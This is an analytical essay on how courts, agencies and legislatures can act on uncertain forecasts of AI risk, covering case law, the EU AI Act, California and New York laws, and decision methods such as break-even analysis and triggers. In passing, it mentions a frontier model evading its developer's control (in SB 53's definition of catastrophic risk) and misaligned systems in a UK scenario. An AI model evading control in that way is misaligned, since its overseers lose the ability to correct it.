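The Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983) concerned a forecast about a permanent underground store for nuclear waste, which nobody had yet built. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider a reactor's environmental effects, including those of its waste, before licensing it. The Commission told its licensing boards to assume that such a store would release nothing once sealed, though it admitted that this was uncertain because water might get in. Its staff had estimated the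 chances of various accidents, such as a large enough meteor hitting a given square kilometre, which they put at once in 50 trillion years.

All eight justices who took part upheld the assumption. It had a limited purpose, and the Commission had deliberately overestimated other releases to offset any optimism in it. The Commission was also making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential". Disclosing the main uncertainties helped the Commission's case, so an agency that published only a central estimate of AI risk would be in a weaker position.

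An agency that concluded a frontier model added almost no risk could expect the same deference as one that concluded the opposite. People who favour AI regulation sometimes cite this deference as if it supported their side, but the forecast in this case was that no harm would occur. The case was also easier than an AI case would be, because nobody seriously disputed the Commission's prediction. The dispute was over whether its licensing boards had to weigh the uncertainty again for each reactor.

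The prediction depended on politics as well as geology, because someone had to choose a site and build the store. More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent store for spent fuel from commercial reactors. Forecasts of AI risk could fail in the same way if they depend on governments having defences ready in time.

### What Loper Bright changed

For forty years, a doctrine called Chevron required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that the doctrine violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Judges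 must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024), in *After Chevron*, call the change significant but warn against overstating it. The Administrative Procedure Act still requires courts to defer to agencies on facts and policy, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion.

Suppose a statute let an agency restrict any AI model that posed "an unreasonable risk". Judges would decide whether a yearly 0.5% chance of an epidemic could ever be unreasonable, because that is partly a question about what the statute means. They would probably still defer to the agency on whether the chance was 0.5% or 0.05%, which is a question of fact and prediction. Under Chevron, the agency would have had an advantage on both questions. Congress could restore much of that advantage by referring to a risk that the agency "determines to be unreasonable",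 or it could put a number in the statute.

The older decisions probably survive Loper Bright, which left standing earlier rulings that particular agency actions were lawful. In Ethyl the judges deferred heavily to EPA's reading of the statute, but they also concluded from the text that it was correct. In 1977 Congress changed the wording to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", which more openly allows for forecasts.

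The major questions doctrine may be a bigger obstacle. Since 2022 the US Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. A ban on frontier models would surely be such a decision, so an agency couldn't safely base it on a general power to protect consumers or commerce.

### What the White House asks of agencies

Executive agencies also have to justify major rules to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose Circular A-4 explains how to compare costs and benefits. One aim of the 2003 version was to make agencies use more formal probability analysis where the science is uncertain. For rules with effects of at least $1 billion a year, agencies should estimate probability distributions for the costs and benefits. If scientists disagree too much for that, agencies can describe several plausible scenarios and the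 evidence for each.

OMB revised Circular A-4 in November 2023, after a review by eight experts. One of them supported a revision with some caveats (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the 2003 one. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) had criticised the 2003 version as vague about harms whose probability nobody can quantify with confidence, and suggested that it may have been outdated even when it was issued.

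The 2003 circular offers one useful method for this problem, called threshold or break-even analysis. The agency works out how large a benefit would have to be to justify the rule's cost, then asks whether a benefit of that size is plausible. Suppose a safeguard costs $1.3 billion a year, an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, and the agency values each death avoided at $13 million. Avoiding those deaths would be worth $1.3 trillion, so the safeguard breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.1 percentage points. In the 2025 biorisk study, the median expert's estimates implied that safeguards would lower it by 0.85 points in one scenario, well above the break-even point.

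However, under the 2003 circular, agencies should focus on people living in the United States and report effects abroad separately. If 4% of the deaths were American, roughly the country's share of the world's population, the safeguard would have to lower the chance by 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the total risk in the scenario. The choice of whose deaths to count changes the result by a factor of 25, however good the forecast is.

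### The precautionary principle in Europe

The European Union's treaties require environmental policy to follow the precautionary principle, and its courts also apply the principle to public health. The principle allows authorities to act against a risk before science has established how large it is, or even that it is real. The leading judgment on how much evidence they need is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (September 2002).

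Farmers added virginiamycin, a Pfizer antibiotic, to animal feed to make the animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, making related human medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition did not think the evidence showed an immediate risk. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, withdrew the drug's authorisation anyway in 1998, and Pfizer sued.

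The court upheld the ban. It held that authorities can't base a preventive measure on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture that hasn't been scientifically verified, and that they can't insist on zero risk. They don't need conclusive proof, as long as the scientific data available at the time adequately support the existence of the risk. The Council could also depart from its advisers' opinion if it gave reasons of at least comparable scientific quality. The court left it to scientists to assess the size of the risk and to political authorities to decide how much risk is acceptable.

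If a court applied this test to AI, the result would probably depend on how much of the route to harm researchers have observed. They have some evidence about several steps towards a biological attack, including AI's results on virology tests and novices' results in a laboratory. A European court might therefore accept a restriction aimed at that route, even though nobody has seen an AI-assisted epidemic. A ban based only on a survey of experts about human extinction would be much closer to conjecture. It would also be hard to defend under Ethyl, though the two courts were interpreting different laws.

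### Forecasts in the AI Act and its Code of Practice

The outright bans in the EU's AI Act mostly cover practices that are already familiar. Fry lists social scoring, the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet, and the inference of emotions at work among the banned uses. The EU considers these contrary to its values or to fundamental rights, and it can ban them without predicting what future models will be able to do. For more speculative risks from general-purpose models, the Act mainly requires developers to assess and reduce them.

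The Act uses a forecast to decide which developers have this duty. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can calculate this in advance, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. The duties can therefore begin before there is a finished model to test.

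Training computation is a rough guide to a model's danger, as parameter count was in the United States. The Act allows for errors in both directions, since a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. As the most advanced models improve, the presumption will cover more models that are far less capable than they are. Such an imprecise threshold is tolerable for triggering a duty to assess risk, though it would be a poor basis for banning a model.

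The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they are meeting these duties. It is voluntary, and its chapter on safety asks signatories to do several things that earlier sections have described:

- Model each systemic risk and estimate its probability and severity, in numbers or in words.
- Define tiers of risk, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.
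- Estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

The Code lets developers give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they can draw on surveys and combined forecasts, but they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. It also invokes the precautionary principle and asks developers to consider current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. A company might give a later date than it expects in order to avoid attention. These forecasts will prove right or wrong within a few years, so the Commission could track each company's accuracy and give less weight to later estimates from companies with poor records.

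Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code requires "state of the art" methods of risk modelling but does not define them, and that experts have not agreed on which methods qualify. A developer could therefore comply with anything from a broad qualitative rating to a detailed simulation. This leaves room for methods to improve but makes it hard for the Commission to show that a particular assessment is inadequate.

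The Code also lets a developer skip some steps, such as independent external evaluation, if a new model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks are already well understood. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. This limits the problem of a moving baseline, although small differences within the margin could still add up if developers kept changing the reference model.

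The Commission needs more evidence to use its stronger powers. It can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", a phrase that fits well with the Pfizer judgment. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer if it refuses. A court reviewing a withdrawal would presumably want more evidence than that the model crossed a computing threshold.

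### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

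The definition sets no minimum probability, so a developer that believes its model adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic has to decide for itself whether that is material. The lack of a minimum would be a serious defect in a law that banned dangerous models, but here, calling a risk material mainly means that the developer has to assess it and explain how it will manage it.

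California's definition also sets a baseline for this kind of help, which is in effect a world without foundation models. The definition excludes information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite textbooks and websites to show that its model adds nothing, but it can't cite a rival's chatbot or a downloadable model under this exclusion.

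SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception should protect an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong. The rule gives developers a reason to record how they reached an estimate, and perhaps also to publish fewer numbers.

California and New York both first considered stricter laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, with a similar prohibition, in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed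 the prohibition and brought the act close to California's current law. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

In both states, duties to plan, publish and report replaced a ban based on predicted harm. Industry lobbying and worries about driving companies away also contributed to the change, so it is weak evidence about what the law would have allowed. The state laws may not last in their present form, because in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

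### What legislatures can do that agencies can't

Evidence requirements probably would not have stopped state legislatures from keeping those prohibitions. An agency has to show a court its reasoning, but American courts give legislatures much more freedom over ordinary economic regulation. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a legislature's choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Congress could therefore require a licence for every model above 10^26 operations because it feared what such models might do, without first finding a significant risk. An agency that did the same under a statute like OSHA's would probably lose in court.

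European legislators have somewhat less freedom, because EU courts can strike down legislation that is disproportionate or rests on a manifest error. The standard is still lenient. In 2010 the EU's highest court upheld limits on a metallic fuel additive despite scientific uncertainty about its dangers. The challenger, Afton Chemical, belonged to the same corporate group as Ethyl.

American legislatures have much less freedom to act on a forecast when a law restricts speech, and this could matter most for open-weight models. Courts have treated source code as speech in some cases, but they have not settled whether model weights are speech too. If they are, a government defending a ban on publishing them would have to show that the harms are real and not merely conjectural, and that the ban would reduce them. A forecast of marginal risk would then be central evidence. A licensing rule for hosted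 models would be easier to defend, because it restricts a commercial service.

Courts can block even a duty to disclose if the harm it is meant to address is too speculative. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court blocked a California law that made some pregnancy centres post notices saying they had no medical licence, because the state's justification was "purely hypothetical". The same phrase appears in the Pfizer judgment, although the legal question there was different. Developers might cite *NIFLA* to challenge a law that made them publish opinions about extinction. A requirement to report test results and incidents should be much safer from challenge, since it covers facts and would burden developers little if the feared harm never occurred.

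Federal proposals range across these categories. The current federal review of frontier models is voluntary, so it needs hardly any proof of risk. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would prohibit developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Congress could justify this testing as a way to get the evidence that the NTIA found missing in 2024. Amodei's plan of November 2026 goes further by letting the government block risky training. If Congress gave an agency that power, the agency could rely on forecasts far more under a standard such as "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" than under a requirement to prove that a model is dangerous.

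Export controls are an exception to almost all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts licensing decisions from the ordinary rules on how courts review agencies. When the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to export two models, the company had little chance of making the department defend its risk estimate in court.

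## Choosing a policy when the estimate cannot be trusted

A government that can legally act on a forecast still has to decide whether acting is worth the cost. The usual method is to multiply the harm by the amount a measure would reduce its probability, then compare the result with the measure's price. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and could prevent an epidemic whose harm the government values at $220 billion. In the 2025 biorisk study, the median expert's answers implied that safeguards would cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points in one scenario. That reduction would be worth $1.87 billion a year, so the government should buy the safeguard. If the safeguard actually cuts the risk by only 0.01 points, it is worth $22 million a year, and the government loses $978 million a year by buying it.

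Both figures are within the range of expert opinion. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the entire risk of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a safeguard can't remove more risk than there is. Averaging the two figures doesn't help much, because a small change in the weights reverses the decision. With equal weights, the average is 0.43 points, which is worth $946 million, so the government should narrowly decline. It should accept if it gives the higher figure a weight of 53%.

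The break-even point is a more useful number to give an official:

break-even cut in risk = yearly cost / harm = $1 billion / $220 billion ≈ 0.45 percentage points

An expert who can't choose between 0.02 and 0.2 points can still say with some confidence that the answer is below 0.45. The break-even point also shows whether the experts' disagreement matters.

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Break-even cut | If the true cut is 0.01 points | If it is 0.85 points |
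|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.005 points | Buy | Buy |
| $1 billion | 0.45 points | Don't buy | Buy |
| $3 billion | 1.4 points | Don't buy | Don't buy |

These two estimates lead to different decisions only on the $1 billion safeguard, so a better estimate would help most there. More extreme estimates could change the other decisions too. For example, a forecaster who puts the total risk at 0.005% might reject even the $10 million safeguard, because it would have to remove about nine-tenths of that risk to pay for itself.

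The break-even cut in probability still depends on how the government values the harm. At the $13 million per death used earlier, it would fall to 0.08 percentage points for an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. The method also becomes uninformative when the harm is nearly unlimited. If human extinction counts as a loss of $1,000 trillion, a measure that might reduce its probability by 0.001 percentage points is worth $10 billion. An opponent can claim with as little evidence that the measure would raise the probability by the same amount, perhaps by delaying research on defences.

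AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* argues that governments need a different kind of regulation when they face uncertainty rather than measurable risk. Several methods for choosing a policy don't require a trusted probability, but each requires some other input instead.

### Doing tolerably in every scenario

One method is to describe several possible futures and look for a policy that works acceptably in all of them. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives civil servants five such futures, which combine six uncertainties, including how fast AI improves, who can access it and how much countries cooperate.

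| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Security measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | International standards keep systems mostly secure, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Many people lose their jobs, and much of the profit goes overseas |
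| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | Misaligned systems pose severe risks, and companies neglect safety in a race |

The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy to each one and see what changes. For example, a licence that applies only to the most capable models could be valuable in Take-Off. In Slow Burn it would mostly add costs, and in Open Frontier it could fail to prevent much of the harm, because people could do damage with widely available models that are much less capable than the best. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help in Open Frontier but would do little about misaligned systems in Take-Off. Officials might therefore choose screening now and prepare a licence that they could introduce quickly.

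Comparing Slow Burn with Open Frontier is probably the most useful part of this exercise. AI progress slows in both scenarios, but the harms are very different, so a regulator who watched only the best models' test scores couldn't tell which scenario was occurring.

The method suits broad, long-term plans that have to survive many surprises, but it depends heavily on who writes the scenarios. For the original set in 2023, the office started with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes, cut them to 13 that seemed coherent, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. A policy could pass all five tests and still fail in one of the rejected futures. The office also gives no likelihoods, so a department could spend heavily to cope with a future that almost nobody expects. Finally, officials have to define "tolerable", because no policy will pass if they refuse to accept any deaths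 in any scenario.

A trial or a new model's test results can rule out some futures, so the Government Office for Science's statement that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data" is too strong for AI. The office itself replaced the 2023 scenarios because so much had changed.

### Minimising the worst regret

Regret is the difference between how a choice turns out and how the best choice would have turned out. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people who have no probabilities should choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. For the $1 billion safeguard, the regrets per year are:

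| | If it cuts risk by 0.85 points | If it cuts risk by 0.01 points | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | $0 | $978 million | $978 million |
| Don't buy | $870 million | $0 | $870 million |

Following the rule means not buying the safeguard. Although the rule doesn't explicitly use probabilities, for a yes-or-no choice like this one it gives the same answer as weighting the two extreme estimates equally and ignoring the rest. If one more forecaster claims that the safeguard would cut the risk by 2 points, the worst regret from not buying rises to $3.4 billion and the decision reverses, even if nobody else finds the claim credible. People who want a particular result therefore have a reason to supply an extreme estimate.

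The rule is more helpful when a government can buy part of a safeguard. If half the safeguard gives half the benefit, buying 47% of it limits the worst regret to $460 million, about half the worst regret from buying all of it or none. A government could, for example, fund a defence in some regions first. But for many AI safeguards, the benefit isn't proportional to the share bought. If only half of the companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers, an attacker can order from the other half.

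### Paying for information first

A government that doesn't know which estimate is right can pay to find out. If it considers the two estimates equally likely, its best choice without more evidence is not to buy the safeguard. With perfect information, there is a 50% chance that it would buy the safeguard and gain $870 million more than the safeguard cost. The information is therefore worth up to $435 million for each year it applies. By comparison, the Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million.

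No trial gives perfect information, and some can't affect the decision. If a repeat of that trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey would put the risk at 0.7% instead of 0.3%. Even if the safeguard removed all of that increase, it would save $880 million a year, less than it costs. Only a higher success rate, such as 50%, could justify buying it. Before paying for a trial, a regulator should write down what it would do after each possible result, and spend the money elsewhere if the action is always the same.

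If the higher estimate is right, each year of study without the safeguard costs an expected net $870 million. Studying first therefore works best when the study is quick and nobody takes an irreversible step in the meantime. It fails when each inconclusive study leads to another, so the government should set a date to decide with whatever evidence it has.

### Triggers and review dates

A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that brings a stated measure into force. The parties can agree on it while they still disagree about the risk, because those who think the event unlikely expect to give up little. A regulator could write one like this:

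> If UK AISI or CAISI publishes a trial in which novices using a new model complete a set laboratory task at least 10 percentage points more often than novices using open-weight model X, no developer may publish the new model's weights for 12 months. The restriction then ends unless the regulator renews it and publishes its reasons.

This specifies the measurement, who takes it, the threshold, what happens when the threshold is reached, and when that ends. The NTIA's 2024 monitoring programme had a similar design, but the agency never set the thresholds.

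The threshold determines how often the trigger is wrong. Suppose each group in the trial has 76 people, about as many as in the Active Site trial, and 6.6% of the comparison group succeed on average.

| Threshold | False alarm, if the model adds nothing | Miss, if it really adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Under 1% | About 50% |
| 5 points | About 13% | About 15% |

The 10-point threshold would miss half of the models whose true difference is exactly 10 points, because chance would often put the measured difference below 10. Lowering the threshold would catch most of them but also cause more false alarms. A larger trial would reduce both kinds of error.

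A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. If a law had imposed heavy restrictions as soon as AI matched expert virologists on a written test, it would have been hard to defend, because a later panel's estimate of the risk was no higher than the earlier baseline. Conversely, a model could add a great deal of risk without passing any of the tests named in the law. A trigger that starts a short pause and a review is therefore safer than one that starts a permanent ban.

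Adaptive rules add a review date, so officials revise the rule even if nothing dramatic has happened. They suit risks that build up gradually, but they depend on somebody carrying out the review on time. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, whereas they now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. Officials who reviewed a rule every two years would have done so only once or twice in that period.

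Whether a law expires by default also matters when Congress is deadlocked. Deadlock ends the protection if the law needs renewal, and preserves an outdated restriction if the law lasts until repealed. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal AI legislation as largely stalled, so deadlock is a practical problem. Congress could instead let an agency adjust thresholds within stated limits, if it grants that power clearly enough to satisfy the courts.

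### Building resilience

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* is a short guide by three researchers, written with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. It suggests making society less vulnerable, limiting how far harm spreads, and preserving the ability to adapt as knowledge improves, rather than focusing on predicting which harm will happen and adjusting policy to that prediction. A hospital, for example, could fix old software, separate the network that runs medical equipment from the one that handles email, and train staff to work when both are down.

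Many such measures are worthwhile even if the AI forecast is wrong, which is their main advantage. Suppose a natural pandemic that does $220 billion of harm has a 1% chance of occurring each year, and a $1 billion yearly programme to make vaccines faster would halve the harm from any pandemic. The programme would prevent an expected $1.1 billion of harm a year from natural pandemics alone. That is more than it costs, so people who disagree completely about AI can agree to fund it.

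However, resilience doesn't remove the need to estimate risk, because a government can't afford to defend everything. It still has to choose between vaccines, power grids and bank security, and to judge measures that are useful only against AI-enabled attacks, it needs the same estimate of AI risk that it couldn't trust. Some defences also take years to build, and the public often pays for them while developers keep the revenue from the models. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that UK searches for "AI resilience" rose 4,500% in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. A minister who receives a resilience plan should ask which harm it reduces and by how much.

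### An open-weight release and a hosted service

The best method depends largely on whether the government can correct a mistake. Suppose a company has finished a model that is either safe or dangerous, and a six-month trial would show which. Each year, a safe model would bring $1 billion of benefits and a dangerous one would do $2 billion of net harm. If the company hosts the model, it can release the model now and withdraw it when the trial ends if it proves dangerous. If the company publishes the weights, the harm from a dangerous model continues for three years, as in the earlier example.

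Waiting for the trial is better if the chance p that the model is dangerous satisfies

p > D / (D + L)

where D is the benefit lost by delaying a safe model and L is the harm avoided by delaying a dangerous one.

| | Open weights | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| D, the cost of a false alarm | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| L, the cost of a miss | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| Wait if the chance of danger is above | 8% | 33% |

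If experts put the chance at 15%, the government should delay the weights and allow the service. Any estimate between 8% and 33% leads to the same two decisions, so the government doesn't need an exact figure. Hosting the model during the trial gives most users its benefits, so less is lost by holding back the weights. It also shows how people use the model. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the part of the agency's 2024 report that compares policy options, describes a similar staged release.

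If a company in another country will publish an equally capable model two months from now, delaying this one prevents only two months of harm, or about $0.33 billion, and the government should wait only if the chance of danger is above 60%. NTIA pointed out more generally that national restrictions leave the risk in place if other countries able to build such models don't restrict them. It also listed drawbacks of restriction that the example leaves out, such as less outside safety research and the loss of talent and investment to more permissive countries.

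The example also assumes that harm occurs at a steady rate, which may make the hosted service look safer than it is. If a user starts an epidemic in the first month, withdrawing the service will not stop it, and there may be no smaller incidents to warn the company first. For rare catastrophes, the harm from underestimating the risk is therefore much closer for hosted models and open weights than the example suggests. Shutting down the service would still prevent a second attack.

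For an open-weight release, these considerations favour gathering more information before the release and basing any trigger on test results, because a trigger based on actual harm would come too late. Resilience is also more important for open-weight models, because defenders will eventually face them whatever one government does. For a hosted service, the government can more often allow the release, require monitoring, and rely on triggers and frequent reviews. It should also test in advance that the company can shut the model off.

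### The dispute over the burden of proof

All these methods leave open who has to produce the evidence and what happens while it is missing. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that refusing to regulate at all until there is strong evidence can prevent people from ever getting that evidence. They point to earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries called for more research to delay action. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

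They also think the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much harder to measure than others, and a technology can look safe until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before the launch that destroyed it. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each launch would still complete nine flights 39% of the time, so nine successful flights are weak evidence of safety.

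Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count, the EU had fully enacted nine of these by February 2025, while the UK and the United States had each fully enacted one, a government institute to study AI.

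Bommasani and 16 co-authors had argued the other side in a 2024 article on science- and evidence-based AI policy. As Casper and colleagues quote it, the article says that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. It proposes four steps: list the risks, study how much AI adds to each, list the possible policies, and draw up a plan that matches policies to future conditions. The last step resembles a set of triggers. Casper and colleagues call the steps easy to agree with but too vague to use, since nobody could tell when they were complete. They also criticise the article for not disclosing the industry affiliations of five of its authors, which is a fair complaint but doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

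The best reply to the tobacco comparison is that the historical examples include only cases in which the people raising the alarm turned out to be right. A list of false alarms might suggest the opposite lesson. The US Surgeon General had also concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so by 1965 the industry was disputing existing evidence, whereas there is much less evidence about AI-enabled epidemics.

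A demand for proof before regulating can be impossible to meet. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". The marginal risk of a model that nobody has built is always a forecast. If Casado's condition applied even to reporting duties, developers could withhold the data needed to satisfy it and then cite the lack of data as a reason not to regulate.

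The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both would hold off on drastic restrictions while evidence is weak, and the 2024 article also called for incident reporting and a registry, although it gave regulators no particular role in them. They mainly disagree about whether governments should compel companies to produce evidence now. Compulsion seems justified for large developers, because they hold most of the evidence and a mistaken reporting duty does limited damage. But NTIA warned that monitoring could be costly for smaller companies and could expose trade secrets. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes another risk, "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply. An agency that requires hundreds of long risk reports but can't afford experts to read them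 may depend on the companies to explain them.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Bommasani later made a somewhat different argument with Kapoor and Narayanan. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a policy that relies on keeping models away from attackers will eventually fail, whatever the marginal risk of any one release. They therefore want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central. This fits *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that changed society but that people could still control.

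They also stress the harm from false alarms, such as resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. This harm can be as large as the risks in the forecasts. The increase in epidemic risk in the 2025 biorisk study implied at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If a restriction removed all of that added risk but also delayed a medical system that would save 1,200 lives a year, the two effects would cancel out. Officials may overlook the patients whom an earlier release would have saved, because nobody can name them, whereas everyone would know about an epidemic. Developers have the opposite bias, because a delay costs them revenue and they would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

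People who want to slow AI can reply that resilience takes time to build and that slowing AI provides that time. Kapoor and colleagues partly agree, writing that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but they object to treating the delay as the goal. A reasonable test for any pause is therefore whether the government has said which defence it will build in that time and how long the work will take.

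### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has gradually asked for stricter rules. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory testing and said that more aggressive regulation might be necessary later. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, then outlined legislation based on five principles:

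1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. Developers submit to testing and audits.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the laboratories.
4. Speed limits prevent AI from improving itself without restraint.
5. Government and industry control the pace of the frontier.

The speed limit Amodei suggested would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he also suggested letting the government block training or releases. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and argues that AI has no fixed chance of causing disaster because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. This is a good argument for comparing the risk under different policies instead of asking for a single probability of disaster.

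Casper and colleagues distinguish process rules from substantive ones. The first three principles are mostly process rules, and the last two are substantive. A government could therefore adopt the first three on current evidence and still ask for more evidence before adopting the last two.

The waiting period suits a government that can't trust its forecasts. If new models contribute little to AI research, making companies wait before using them for it has little downside. The downside is larger if the models contribute a lot, but that is also when progress is most likely to outrun safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) mentions METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so the wait would probably have a noticeable effect. It would not stop progress, because researchers could keep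 using older models.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but half for one with $40 million.

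Amodei's supporters can answer that the proposal is for frontier AI and that a law could exempt small developers. However, VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise. An exemption based on company size would protect competition but leave small companies' models uncovered. A better rule would probably put the duty on whoever first publishes a model above a stated level of capability. A business that adapts an existing public model to do its bookkeeping would then have no duty, unless it added a dangerous ability, for example by training the model on virology data.

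Some supporters of regulation also distrust Anthropic as its advocate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The November plan partly addresses this concern by calling for law, on the grounds that voluntary promises can't bind everyone. Anthropic's own conduct supports that reasoning. The Straits Times reports that the company adopted a wait of only 14 days, rather than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and says this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That suggests the delay was useful, although the number doesn't show how serious the issues were.

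A company's interest in a rule is a reason to check details such as who pays and who is exempt. But the interests of companies that support or oppose the rule aren't evidence about the size of the risk. The details matter most for the power to block a model. A mistaken wait ends within 90 days, but a mistaken block could last for years if the developer had to prove its model was safe. Congress could limit that damage by making each block expire after a few months unless the government published new evidence for extending it.
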